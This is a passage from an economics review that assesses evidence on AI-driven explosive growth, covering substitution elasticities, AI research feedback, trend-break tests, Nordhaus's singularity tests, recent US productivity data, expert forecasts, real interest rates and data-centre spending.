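An obvious criticism of the weak-links results is that Jones and Tonetti assumed their conclusion. They fixed σ at 0.3, which means that tasks cannot easily replace each other, so unlimited progress in some of them achieves little.

They defend their choice of σ with estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. One review of many studies favours an elasticity of 0.3, and two recent papers put it at 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates should overstate σ, because they also include the replacement of people by machines within a task, which the model treats separately. However, Nordhaus could not distinguish the elasticity between capital and labour from one. If it is close to one, the upper limit it sets on σ is too high to be very useful.

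Jones and Tonetti also cite the fall in computers' share of income since about 2000, from 4.3% to 3.0%. A falling share points to an elasticity below one, but perhaps only slightly below one. If the relative price of computing equipment fell by 20% a year for 25 years and computers kept doing the same set of tasks, an elasticity of about 0.94 would explain the decline in share. An elasticity of 0.3 would have reduced the share to less than 0.1%.

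The low elasticity can still be right if computers kept taking on new tasks, which would have held their share up. Jones and Tonetti believe this happened. But the data fit an elasticity near one with few newly automated tasks just as well as a low elasticity with many.

The value of σ also depends on what counts as a task. Carrying letters was once essential, and email made most of it unnecessary. If the task is carrying letters, people replaced it with a different task, so σ should be fairly high. If the task is sending a message, they found a new way to do the same task, and σ can be low. Jones and Tonetti define tasks in the second, broader way. In their example, farmers tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. This is reasonable, but a forecaster can also more easily imagine machines taking over a broad task completely, which makes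 a low σ less of an obstacle to predicting acceleration.

The criticism is therefore only partly right. The low elasticity limits the gain from automating a fixed set of tasks, but it doesn't rule out explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti's second simulation also uses σ = 0.3, and income still becomes infinite once machines have taken over the last essential tasks. Their slow forecast depends as much on how quickly machines take over those tasks as on the low elasticity.

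### How strong the feedback is now

Benjamin Jones, in his review of Davidson's report, saw no sign that machine learning was close to taking over general cognitive work. AI companies now use their own models to help develop new ones, so economists can begin to measure directly part of the feedback from AI to its own development. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress without more researchers or more computing power.

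They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Suppose a new model scores one point higher than the last. It makes AI research more productive, researchers find more efficient algorithms, and these raise the score of the next model. If the extra point eventually leads to more than one further point, progress accelerates by itself. If it leads to less, the effect shrinks with each round. The condition for acceleration is

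a · r · c > 1

where a is the growth of algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth of research inputs, r is the proportional increase in research productivity from one extra index point, and c is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7).

Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which makes *a* about 1. The relationship between the index and the computing power used to train each model gives a *c* of about 6.5. The condition therefore requires *r* to exceed 1/6.5, which means each index point must make research at least 15% more productive.

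To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which engineers at the AI company Anthropic said that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Over roughly the same period, the company's best models gained 16 index points. The engineers' reported gain works out to about 9% per point, so each extra point leads to a little more than half of another. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have needed to become nearly twelve times as productive.

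Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the feedback even weaker. A survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% per point. But they think the feedback is getting stronger, because recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did.

The threshold is also uncertain. They list another estimate, in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three times. If research inputs still tripled each year, *a* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below their estimate of 9%. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than that, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

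The calculation is better evidence that the feedback is substantial than that it is below the threshold. Two of the paper's authors discussed an earlier version in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They called the calibration "very loose" and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration in AI research would not necessarily spread to the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. AI systems can train on tasks whose results are quick to check, such as making a program run faster, and may improve at these long before they can do messier work. Progress on the narrow tasks could also stall. If an AI system helps with only one of two necessary parts of training, the other part soon accounts for most of the cost. This is the weak-links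 problem within AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a slower feedback, in which more capable AI raises output and the extra output pays for more computing and data. They do not estimate its strength for the whole economy. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. The feedback is easier to see within AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year and helps fund the next models. A company can grow this way for some time with little effect on GDP, but its growth eventually depends on what the rest of the economy will pay for.

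### What past data can settle

Past data are most accurate on the size of each sector, because statisticians record spending on software, computers and wages every year. As long as these shares of total spending stay the same, they limit how much progress in one sector can add to growth.

Estimates of the return to research are less certain because they depend on how one counts researchers and ideas. But the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is good enough to explain why growth could stop accelerating once extra output no longer increased the population.

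The uncertainty about the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is more serious. Most estimates lie between 0.3 and 0.7, while Nordhaus finds a value near one. These estimates are some evidence that the elasticity for past machines was below 2. But Nordhaus's estimate does not rule out either 0.8 or 1.25, and in his model an elasticity of 0.8 leads to stagnation while 1.25 leads to unlimited growth. Machines that can do most human jobs might also have a different elasticity from any machine so far.

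Historical data cannot establish whether some tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti ran their first simulation under three different assumptions about this. In the first version, people always keep about 3% of tasks. In the second, machines eventually do every task, and in the third, the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. All three versions start from the same historical data, and their growth rates are almost identical for the next 75 years. After that, growth slows towards 0.5% a year in the first version and explodes in the second.

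## Tests for a break in the economy's trend

Models that predict very different long-run outcomes can predict the same growth for the first few decades, so forecasters also look in the data for direct signs that growth has changed. They use a trend-break test to check whether one average growth rate is enough to describe a series or two are needed, one before some date and another after it.

Suppose US output per hour grew by an average of 1.5% a year for decades and then by 2.5% a year for five years. Growth varies a lot from year to year, so any two periods will have somewhat different averages. A test for a break in the trend compares the one-percentage-point difference with the differences that chance alone would usually produce.

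The threshold for detecting a break also depends on how researchers choose the date. If they have a reason from outside the series to suspect a particular year, the difference passes the usual 5% test when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance difference). Often, though, researchers try every possible year and keep the one with the largest difference. Twenty independent tests would have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but it is still far above 5%. For a search over the middle 70% of a series, the threshold has to be almost three standard errors to keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%.

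Researchers can search for a break date without meaning to. If they notice that productivity has picked up and then test the year in which it did, they should use the higher threshold. They could use the lower one if they chose the date, such as the release of ChatGPT, before looking at any growth figures.

### How long detection takes

If annual growth has a standard deviation of s, the average of n years has a standard error of s / √n. To detect a change of size Δ reliably, a researcher needs Δ to be about 2.8 standard errors. The first 1.96 of these get the result past the 5% test. The other 0.84 give the test an 80% chance of noticing a change that has really happened, since bad luck can hide a true rise. Setting Δ equal to 2.8 · s / √n and solving for n gives

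n = (2.8 · s / Δ)²

Annual growth in US output per hour has typically had a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points in recent decades. The table shows how the wait changes if the true figure is slightly lower or higher.

| Change in growth | s = 1.0 | s = 1.3 | s = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 31 years | 53 years | 80 years |
| 1 point | 8 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| 2 points | 2 years | 3.3 years | 5 years |
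| 5 points | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 0.8 years |

The wait is inversely proportional to the square of Δ, so a change five times as large can be detected 25 times as fast. A jump towards explosive growth would be obvious almost as soon as statisticians could publish the figures. If growth rose from 1.5% to 2.5% a year, living standards would double in about 28 years instead of 47, but economists might need more than a decade to be sure that growth had risen.

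Three years of data are far too few to estimate s, and 2023 to 2025 included no recession. CME Group lists official growth in output per hour of 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025. The standard deviation of these figures is only 0.5 points. Using it as s would cut the wait to detect a one-point rise to about two years.

The formula also understates the wait because it assumes the old average is known. If the researcher has to estimate that average from m earlier years, the error in the estimate adds s²/m to the variance. With fifty earlier years, the wait to detect a one-point rise grows from 13 years to 18. With only twelve, the old average is so uncertain that no number of new years would meet the same standard.

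### The breaks of 1973 and 1995

Growth in US output per hour fell from 3.3% to 1.5% a year after 1973, according to Crafts and Woltjer's figures. By the formula, a fall that large should take about four years to detect, but only if the observer already suspects the right date. At the time, observers could easily have blamed temporary causes, since there had been an oil shock and a deep recession.

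The rise after 1995 was only about half as large, at 0.9 points, so the formula gives a wait of about 16 years. The boom ended around 2004, after nine years of faster growth. At that point, a test of annual productivity figures for a break at the correct date would have had only about an even chance of detecting the rise.

Rochelle Edge, Thomas Laubach and John Williams, economists at the US Federal Reserve, studied how forecasters learned about both changes from the data available at the time. Forecasts of long-run productivity growth changed much as if economists revised them by a small fraction of each new surprise in the data. For example, if true growth rises from 1.5% to 2.5% and a forecaster closes a tenth of the remaining gap each year, the forecast is only 1.9% after five years. Slow revision is sensible when data are noisy, because a forecaster who reacted fully to every good year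 would have announced many breaks that never happened.

Later revisions to the data also made the acceleration of the 1990s clearer to economists looking back than it was to people at the time. In 1999 the US Commerce Department began to count business software as investment, which raised measured growth for the decade.

James Kahn and Robert Rich found a way to detect breaks sooner. They concluded that productivity figures alone gave too little evidence of a switch to slower growth in the early 1970s or back to faster growth in the mid-1990s, so they added data on consumption and workers' pay, which should also grow faster if productivity has risen permanently. The combined data pointed to both switches, and they calculated that their method would have detected the second within about two years.

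That is a large improvement on 16 years, although Kahn and Rich designed the method after seeing what happened. The method also could not have shown how long the faster growth would last. A test can establish that two periods had different average growth rates, but the 1995 acceleration passed their test and still faded within a decade.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus also looked beyond productivity when he proposed tests for what he calls the economic singularity, which he dates to the moment when growth passes 20% a year. His growth model, in which computers gradually replace labour, predicts how several statistics should move as that moment approaches. He checked each prediction against US data, and the table gives the results from the 2017 version of his paper.

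| Prediction | US evidence | Result | Time until growth passes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above one) | Elasticity close to one | Ambiguous | none given |
| Productivity growth rises | Growth peaked in the 1950s | Negative | none given |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive | about 100 years, give or take 20 |
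| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative | none given |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Rising, especially software and other intellectual property | Positive | more than 100 years |
| Unmeasured progress in IT raises productivity in other industries | No broad rise | Negative | none given |

The second test is the most direct because the theory predicts rising growth. Nordhaus points out that the test is a poor diagnostic on its own, since productivity can speed up for reasons unrelated to computers. But a fall in growth, whatever its cause, counts against the theory.

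For the third test, Nordhaus used his simulation, in which growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income reaches 80%. The share in US business was about 40% in 2015 and rising by 0.47 points a year. At that rate, it would reach 80% around 2100. He thinks the measured rise is probably an upper limit, because some of it may reflect housing or errors in separating capital income from labour income. Nobody fully understands why the share has risen, so the trend may have little to do with computers.

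More recent data barely change the answer. Labour's share of output in US business outside farming fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That leaves 47% for capital. At Nordhaus's old rate of increase, capital's share would take another seventy years to reach 80%.

The fourth test is the least convincing, because it is not clear which way the ratio of capital to output should move. Suppose an economy's capital is worth three years of output and it invests a quarter of its output each year. Its capital can then grow by at most 0.25 / 3, or about 8% a year. At the same investment rate, capital could grow by 30% a year only if it were worth no more than ten months of output. Very fast growth therefore seems to need a low ratio. Nordhaus adjusts capital for quality,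 which makes the ratio rise at first in his model, but his equations imply that it levels off once information capital accounts for nearly all production. The ratio's slow fall since 1960 is weak evidence in either direction.

In the fifth test, software and similar assets grew as a share of all capital, but the share of computers and other information-processing equipment had recently declined. This fits the earlier finding that computing got cheaper about as fast as people bought more of it.

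The sixth test responds to the common objection that official statistics miss much of Silicon Valley's progress. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that productivity was exploding without anyone measuring it. Nordhaus agrees that statisticians understate growth in some products, such as mobile phones. But if an airline's computers were improving much faster than the statistics record, statisticians would attribute the resulting gains to the airline's own efficiency, so total factor productivity (TFP) would rise in air travel and other industries that use computers. Nordhaus found no broad rise of this kind through 2014. The test is a clever way to detect unmeasured progress in the equipment businesses use, but it would miss gains that go directly to consumers, such as free online services.

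Nordhaus also looked for Baumol's cost euphoria, a shift in spending towards the products whose prices fall fastest. He compared price and spending changes for 89 categories of US consumption since 1929 and found that spending had shifted slightly away from those products, enough to lower consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. This drag is much too small to rule out acceleration from another source. Six information-technology categories together took a rising share of spending as their prices fell, but the pattern was not consistent across the six.

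### Later versions and objections

The list of tests changed between drafts. Futurism reported on a version with seven indicators, two of which pointed towards a singularity. A forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, describes tests based on falling prices for capital goods and faster wage growth, neither of which is among the six tests in the 2017 version. It also lists only two tests as passed, capital's share of income and the share of information capital, so the overall result did not depend on which list Nordhaus used.

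Nordhaus published the final version in an economics journal in 2021. In its introduction, reproduced in *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), he describes the same verdict more cautiously, calling the finding that the singularity is not near a "tentative conclusion" and presenting the tests as a source of early warning.

Hanson himself expects a sudden jump in growth, but in *Failed Singularity Model* he says that the data contradicted four of the six predictions, and that the two successes implied a wait of a century or more. Nordhaus counts only three clear failures, since he calls the evidence on elasticity ambiguous. Hanson concluded that this model had failed and challenged others to produce an equally concrete one that fitted the data better. This is a fair standard, because many forecasts of a singularity make no prediction about wages or capital that anyone could check in advance.

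A more serious problem is the use of straight lines to date an event that is supposed to be sudden. Suppose growth starts at 2% a year and AI adds 0.25 points in the first year, an amount that then doubles every year. In the third year, growth is 3%. Extending a straight line through the first three years would predict 30% growth after another 72 years, but growth would reach that level in five.

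Replacing the straight line with a curve would not solve this. In Nordhaus's model, if effective capital per worker grows by a steady percentage, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share should too. Extrapolating the rise since 2000 in this way gives about 90 years until capital's share reaches 80%, compared with 85 on the straight line. Both estimates depend almost entirely on the assumption that nothing will speed up, which is the point in dispute.

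In the same example, a simple trend-break test would probably detect the change in the fifth year, when growth reached 6%. That would give three years' warning before growth passed 30%. The tests are much better at detecting an acceleration that has begun than at ruling out one that has not. Davidson makes a similar point about the longer record, arguing that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out a rise when economists do not fully understand what caused earlier ones.

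One participant in the forum discussion also makes a good argument for giving the tests some weight. The participant thinks that acceleration tends to persist, so a period of slow growth makes further slow growth more likely, and the stagnation of recent decades should delay any expected take-off by at least 20 to 40 years. The participant still thinks a much earlier singularity is possible, and criticises Nordhaus for relying on a short run of data and a model with strong assumptions. Both judgements seem right. The tests make an early acceleration somewhat less likely, but they cannot support a date as precise as 2100.

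### The Stanford tracker

In *Tracking the economic singularity*, researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab follow twelve US indicators of a possible transformation by AI, which they update every month. They kept three of Nordhaus's six tests, those for productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital. They dropped the tests for elasticity and unmeasured productivity because good estimates are hard to maintain. They also dropped the ratio of capital to output because they expect it to fall once growth depends mainly on capital.

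The new indicators include interest rates, energy use and what the researchers call the network-adjusted private capital share. This last measure is the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, counted across the whole supply chain. The supply chain matters because a computer maker may employ few people but buy parts from factories that employ many. If machines could mine the materials, make the parts and assemble new machines without human help, the share would reach 100%.

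To grade an indicator, the researchers fit a straight trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019, allowing for the tendency of one high year to follow another. They then simulate thousands of possible present values, assuming that the indicator stopped trending in 2010 and has since only fluctuated around its 2010 level. They compare the indicator's average over the latest year with these simulations.

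| Position among the simulated values | Grade |
|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Contradictory evidence |
| Between 20% and 80% | Neutral evidence |
| Between 80% and 95% | Mild evidence |
| Highest 5% | Strong evidence |

On 1 July 2026, six indicators were neutral, four were mild, two were strong and none was contradictory. The neutral indicators were output growth, TFP growth, labour productivity growth, energy consumption and both versions of the network-adjusted capital share. The mild ones were real interest rates, electricity generation, information-processing equipment as a share of all business equipment, and software as a share of software and research assets. The strong ones were capital's share of income, and software and research as a share of all business capital.

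If nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the twelve indicators would reach mild or strong by chance, and six did. But the grading rule exaggerates the evidence for a break, because an indicator can earn a strong grade without any change in its trend. For example, a share that has risen by 0.3 points every year since 1997 would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level by 2026, and may well be graded strong. The researchers describe both of the actual strong readings as continuing their historical upward trends. They chose the rule deliberately, because a long rise in capital's share is part of what they want to detect. The grades therefore measure how far the economy has moved towards automation, not whether it has started to move faster.

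One of the mild readings is the share of business equipment that is information-processing equipment. That share has only returned to its level of the early 2000s, and the earlier peak led to no lasting acceleration. The grades can also change with small movements in the data. Real interest rates were graded neutral in an earlier version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page, although the written assessment of them was the same as in July.

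The network-adjusted share for electronics may be the most useful of the twelve. It comes closer than a country's overall capital share to measuring whether machines are beginning to produce more machines with little labour, the feedback that most models of explosive growth rely on. The overall share can also rise because house rents go up or large firms earn higher profits. The electronics share was flat or falling slightly. The tracker's conclusion that there is "no decisive evidence" of a transformation is a fair reading of the whole set.

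### US productivity since 2019

Much of the recent argument concerns US productivity growth in 2025. Early in 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab and co-wrote the paper on the productivity J-curve, estimated it at about 2.7% and saw this as a sign that AI was starting to raise productivity. The official figure, published later, was 2.2%, down from 3.0% in 2024.

Even growth of 2.7% would have been weak evidence of a break in the trend. If the long-run average were still 1.5% and annual growth had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, growth would be at least that high by chance in about one year in six. It would reach 2.2% or more in about three years in ten.

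Several years together are more informative. The Tribune reports that output per hour has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. If it continued, the difference of 0.7 points would leave output per hour 15% higher after twenty years. But the new period had lasted less than seven years, and a rise of that size takes about 27 years to detect reliably. Chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about one in six periods as long as the new one, or one in four if we allow for uncertainty about the earlier average.

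Whether recent growth looks unusual also depends on the baseline. Growth since 2019 looks fast compared with the weak years after the 2008 financial crisis, but it is not unusual in the Stanford tracker, whose history includes the boom of the late 1990s.

The latest figures have not made the picture much clearer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Individual quarters moved around much more:

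| Period | Growth in output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 and first quarter of 2026, average | about 1.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% |

The second row is inferred from the other quarters and the growth over the whole year. Someone who looked at only one row could easily conclude that a new era had begun (from the first or last) or that it was over (from the second).

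The most recent figure for productivity growth over the year, 2.1%, will probably rise. Later in November 2026, the Commerce Department revised third-quarter growth in gross domestic product from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026). If that added about a percentage point to the quarter's annualised productivity growth, growth over the year would be between 2.3% and 2.4%.

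These results are incompatible with explosive growth having already begun in the United States. A five-percentage-point acceleration would have pushed annual growth above 6%, and no plausible data revision would raise measured growth to that level. A rise of half a point or a full point, similar to the IT boom, remains possible.

### Explanations for the faster growth

AI can raise productivity, but productivity can also rise for a time when demand grows and firms put off hiring. In the third quarter of 2026, business output rose at an annual rate of 3.7% while hours worked rose by only 0.1%. Machines may have done the extra work, existing staff may have worked harder, or firms may have waited to see whether the demand would last before hiring.

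Revised job counts explain another part of the improvement. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 and left output unchanged. If output grows by 2.5% and the estimate of growth in hours is revised from 0.5% to zero, measured productivity growth rises from 2% to 2.5% without any change in actual work or output. Together with the figure for the final quarter of 2025, these revisions raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. This widened the lead over the previous period from 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, so more than a quarter of the current lead came from a single release.

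The lead may still be real. The new job counts are probably better than the old ones, and Brynjolfsson was right to use them. But one revision changed the result a lot, so another could change it again, especially if later data lower output as well.

The data-centre boom complicates matters further. Building data centres adds to output straight away, and a shift towards this kind of work can also raise average output per hour. Suppose the people involved produce three times as much per hour as everyone else, in dollars, and their share of all hours rises from 1% to 2%. Average output per hour then rises by about 2%, with no improvement in any job. Over four years, this would add half a point to annual growth, and the effect would end when the investment boom stopped expanding. (The investment also reflects what firms expect from AI, but expectations are a different kind of evidence.)

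However, official figures could be understating growth if AI is in the early part of a productivity J-curve.

Researchers can't separate these explanations within a useful time using the national total, but they might with more detailed data. Splitting the growth in output per hour into TFP and the effect of extra equipment would help test the investment explanation. If data centres are behind the improvement, extra equipment should account for most of it and TFP growth should remain ordinary, as it was in the Stanford tracker's July reading. Researchers could also leave out the industries that build and equip data centres. If growth in the rest of the economy dropped back to about 1.5%, the investment boom would be the likely cause.

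The best way to test for an effect of AI itself is to compare industries that use it heavily with those that hardly use it, as David and Wright did for electric motors. If AI is raising productivity, growth should have picked up most in fields such as software, finance and customer support. An equal rise in industries that use little AI would point to the business cycle or to measurement. Following fifty industries for three years also provides up to 150 observations instead of three, though they are not fully independent because a boom or recession affects many industries at once. In the third quarter, productivity rose by only 0.3% in manufacturing but by 3.6% in business as a whole, so the gains must have come mainly from services and construction. AI, delayed hiring and data-centre building would each explain that pattern about equally well.

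If the cyclical explanation is right and firms have been putting off hiring, hours should eventually catch up and productivity growth should fall below its average for a while. Productivity growth that stayed above 2% through a year or two of strong hiring would be difficult to explain as cyclical. Statisticians will settle the question about revisions as they replace survey estimates of employment with nearly complete counts from employers' tax records.

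A larger acceleration would be much easier to detect. Starting from an average of 1.5%, two years of growth averaging more than 3.3% would pass the ordinary test, and two years averaging more than 4.2% would pass even the stricter test for a break date found by searching the data. The main exception is the period just after a recession, when output often recovers before firms start hiring again.

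## Expert forecasts and market prices

Productivity figures can show an acceleration only after it has begun. Forecasts and asset prices can change sooner, because forecasters and investors may know things that past data don't include, such as what AI systems under development can do or how much companies plan to spend on them. But they also consider past growth, and an economist who predicts 2% growth because growth has been about 2% for a century adds no new information.

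### What economists and forecasters expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters (often called superforecasters) and 401 members of the public about AI and the US economy. These sample sizes come from a shorter account with the same title by the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

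The researchers described three levels of ability that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all the jobs that take five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Respondents gave a probability for each scenario, then forecast growth overall and under each scenario.

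The average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61.4%. Yet the median respondent in every group, including employees of AI companies, expected US output to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. After twenty years, growth of 2.5% would leave the economy 17% larger than growth of 1.7% would.

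Even in the rapid scenario, economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year, which would double output in twenty years. Karger and colleagues compare this rate to American growth after the Second World War.

Economists explained their overall forecasts by citing past growth rates, slow adoption, demographic change and the usual pattern of general-purpose technologies. Those forecasts are therefore partly a restatement of the old trend. The forecasts for the rapid scenario are more useful, since no historical data cover an economy with machines that can do most human work, but economists were much less certain about them.

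Experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expected it at different times. Better AI test scores alone would therefore do little to resolve the disagreement.

A growth forecast of 3.5% is about what weak links would imply if AI could do only cognitive work. In the earlier calculation, unlimited cognitive work raised output by 19% to 48%. Spread over twenty years, that would lift annual growth from the 1.7% baseline to between 2.6% and 3.7%. But in the rapid scenario AI can also do most physical tasks, so economists who took the scenario literally should probably have forecast faster growth.

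Medians also hide small chances of extreme outcomes. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90% chance of 2.5% growth for twenty years and a 10% chance of 30% growth. The median forecast is 2.5%, but the average outcome is an economy about twenty times its present size. One of the superforecasters, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, predicted growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, enough to multiply output about 260-fold. One such answer has almost no effect on a group's median.

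An earlier survey shows how much the answer options can affect the results. In 2023 the Centre for Macroeconomics asked European economists how AI would affect global growth over the next decade. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reports that 64% chose an increase to between 4% and 6%, and 36% chose no change. Many of the 64% commented that they expected a smaller increase.

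### Claims of double-digit growth

Some people in the AI industry expect much faster growth. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists several of their claims. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that the coming decade "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop equates this with growth of 100% a year, but Douglas's quoted advice doesn't include a doubling time, and a single doubling over the decade would require growth of only 7% a year.

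In a Forbes interview in May 2026, Elon Musk said the economy would probably double in five or six years, which means growth of 12% to 15% a year.

The median employee of an AI company in Karger and colleagues' survey did not share these expectations. Industry leaders may know more about future systems than most of their staff do, but they also raise money from investors who hope for very fast growth.

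Economists who expect modest gains compare AI with technologies such as electricity. Forecasters who expect 30% growth point out, as Chow and colleagues do, that growth rose about tenfold with the Industrial Revolution and could do so again. Neither precedent supports growth of 10–15% especially well. The closest cases are the East Asian economies, where income per head rose by 8% to 10% a year for 25 or 30 years, but they were catching up with richer countries.

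Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate how much output would rise under Amodei's prediction of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems running at ten to a hundred times human speed. If these systems equalled 300 million extra workers, each producing $175,000 a year, they would add $52 trillion to annual output, compared with the roughly $31.5 trillion the US economy produces now. But $175,000 is what a cognitive worker adds today. With 300 million more of them, each would probably add much less, unless other inputs grew as well.

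### The interest-rate test

Chow and colleagues propose using interest rates to find out what investors expect. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes up real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In the simplest case,

r = ρ + g / ψ

where r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per head. Impatience, including the risk of dying, is ρ, and ψ measures how willing people are to move spending between years in return for interest. If ρ is 1% and ψ is 1, growth of 1% implies a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. Economists usually put ψ between 0.2 and 2, so 30% growth could imply any rate from 16% to 151%. All of these would be extraordinary.

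The US government sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure real interest rates directly. On 23 November 2026, ten-year TIPS yielded 2.78% and thirty-year TIPS yielded 3.19%, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). With the same ρ and ψ, these yields imply that investors expect consumption per head to grow by 1.8% a year over ten years and 2.2% a year over thirty, close to the old trend.

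This match is partly luck. The data page *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026) shows a low of −0.44% in November 2021. The same formula implies that investors then expected Americans to become about a third poorer over thirty years, which is hard to believe. The rate has since risen by 3.6 percentage points, but the surveys show no comparable rise in expected growth.

The recent rise in real interest rates has more ordinary explanations. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) finds large jumps after the US "Liberation Day" tariff announcement and after the start of the war between the United States and Iran. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes most of the 2026 increase to an inflation shock. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that by November investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise its interest rate.

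The test is also much weaker when investors are unsure whether growth will accelerate. Suppose consumption normally grows by 1% a year, but there is some chance that growth will jump to 30% in twenty years and stay there. The table shows the yield on a thirty-year bond, with ρ at 1% and ψ at 1.

| Chance of the jump | Thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
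| 100% | 11.7% |

A dollar paid in thirty years is worth 55 cents today if growth stays normal, but only 3 cents if growth explodes, because people will then be so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters. With a 10% chance of explosive growth, a bond paying that dollar is worth 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 3, or about 50 cents, which raises its yield from 2% to 2.3%. Current yields are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth within twenty years. Investors could still see a 10% chance of it, because the extra 0.3 percentage points would be too small to distinguish from the effects of wars, tariffs and central banks.

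Chow and colleagues also describe cases in which expected growth would not raise interest rates. If AI leads to new products that people badly want, people may keep saving to buy them, however rich they become. And if people care only about being richer than others, growth that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less.

In a model by Maresca (2025), households compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives. Interest rates still rise well in advance, but they move away from the return on productive capital. A high rate would then partly reflect this competition for wealth.

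Investors could also be wrong. Long-term interest rates were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published their argument as a forum post, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within thirty to fifty years or markets were badly underestimating it.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tried to isolate the effect of AI news by studying bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors took each release as a sign of faster growth. The falls came mainly around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

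In the simplest model, a typical release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Other possible explanations are that AI profits may go to wealthy people who save most of what they earn, which would increase demand for safe bonds, or that faster growth may make government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell these explanations apart with their data. Thirty falls in yields of 0.1 points each would add up to three points if none reversed, but long-term real yields in 2026 were the highest in more than twenty years, so either the effect of the releases faded or other forces more than offset it.

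If good news about AI can lower yields, the interest-rate test has a serious problem, because a low yield no longer shows that investors expect slow progress.

### What company spending implies

Companies that build data centres also reveal something about their expectations, because the investment pays off only if AI earns enough. Wachter and Wachter collected data on the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

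| Year | Spending ($ billion) | Relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (company and analyst forecasts) | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (their estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% |

(The percentages are approximate because some of the spending takes place outside the United States.)

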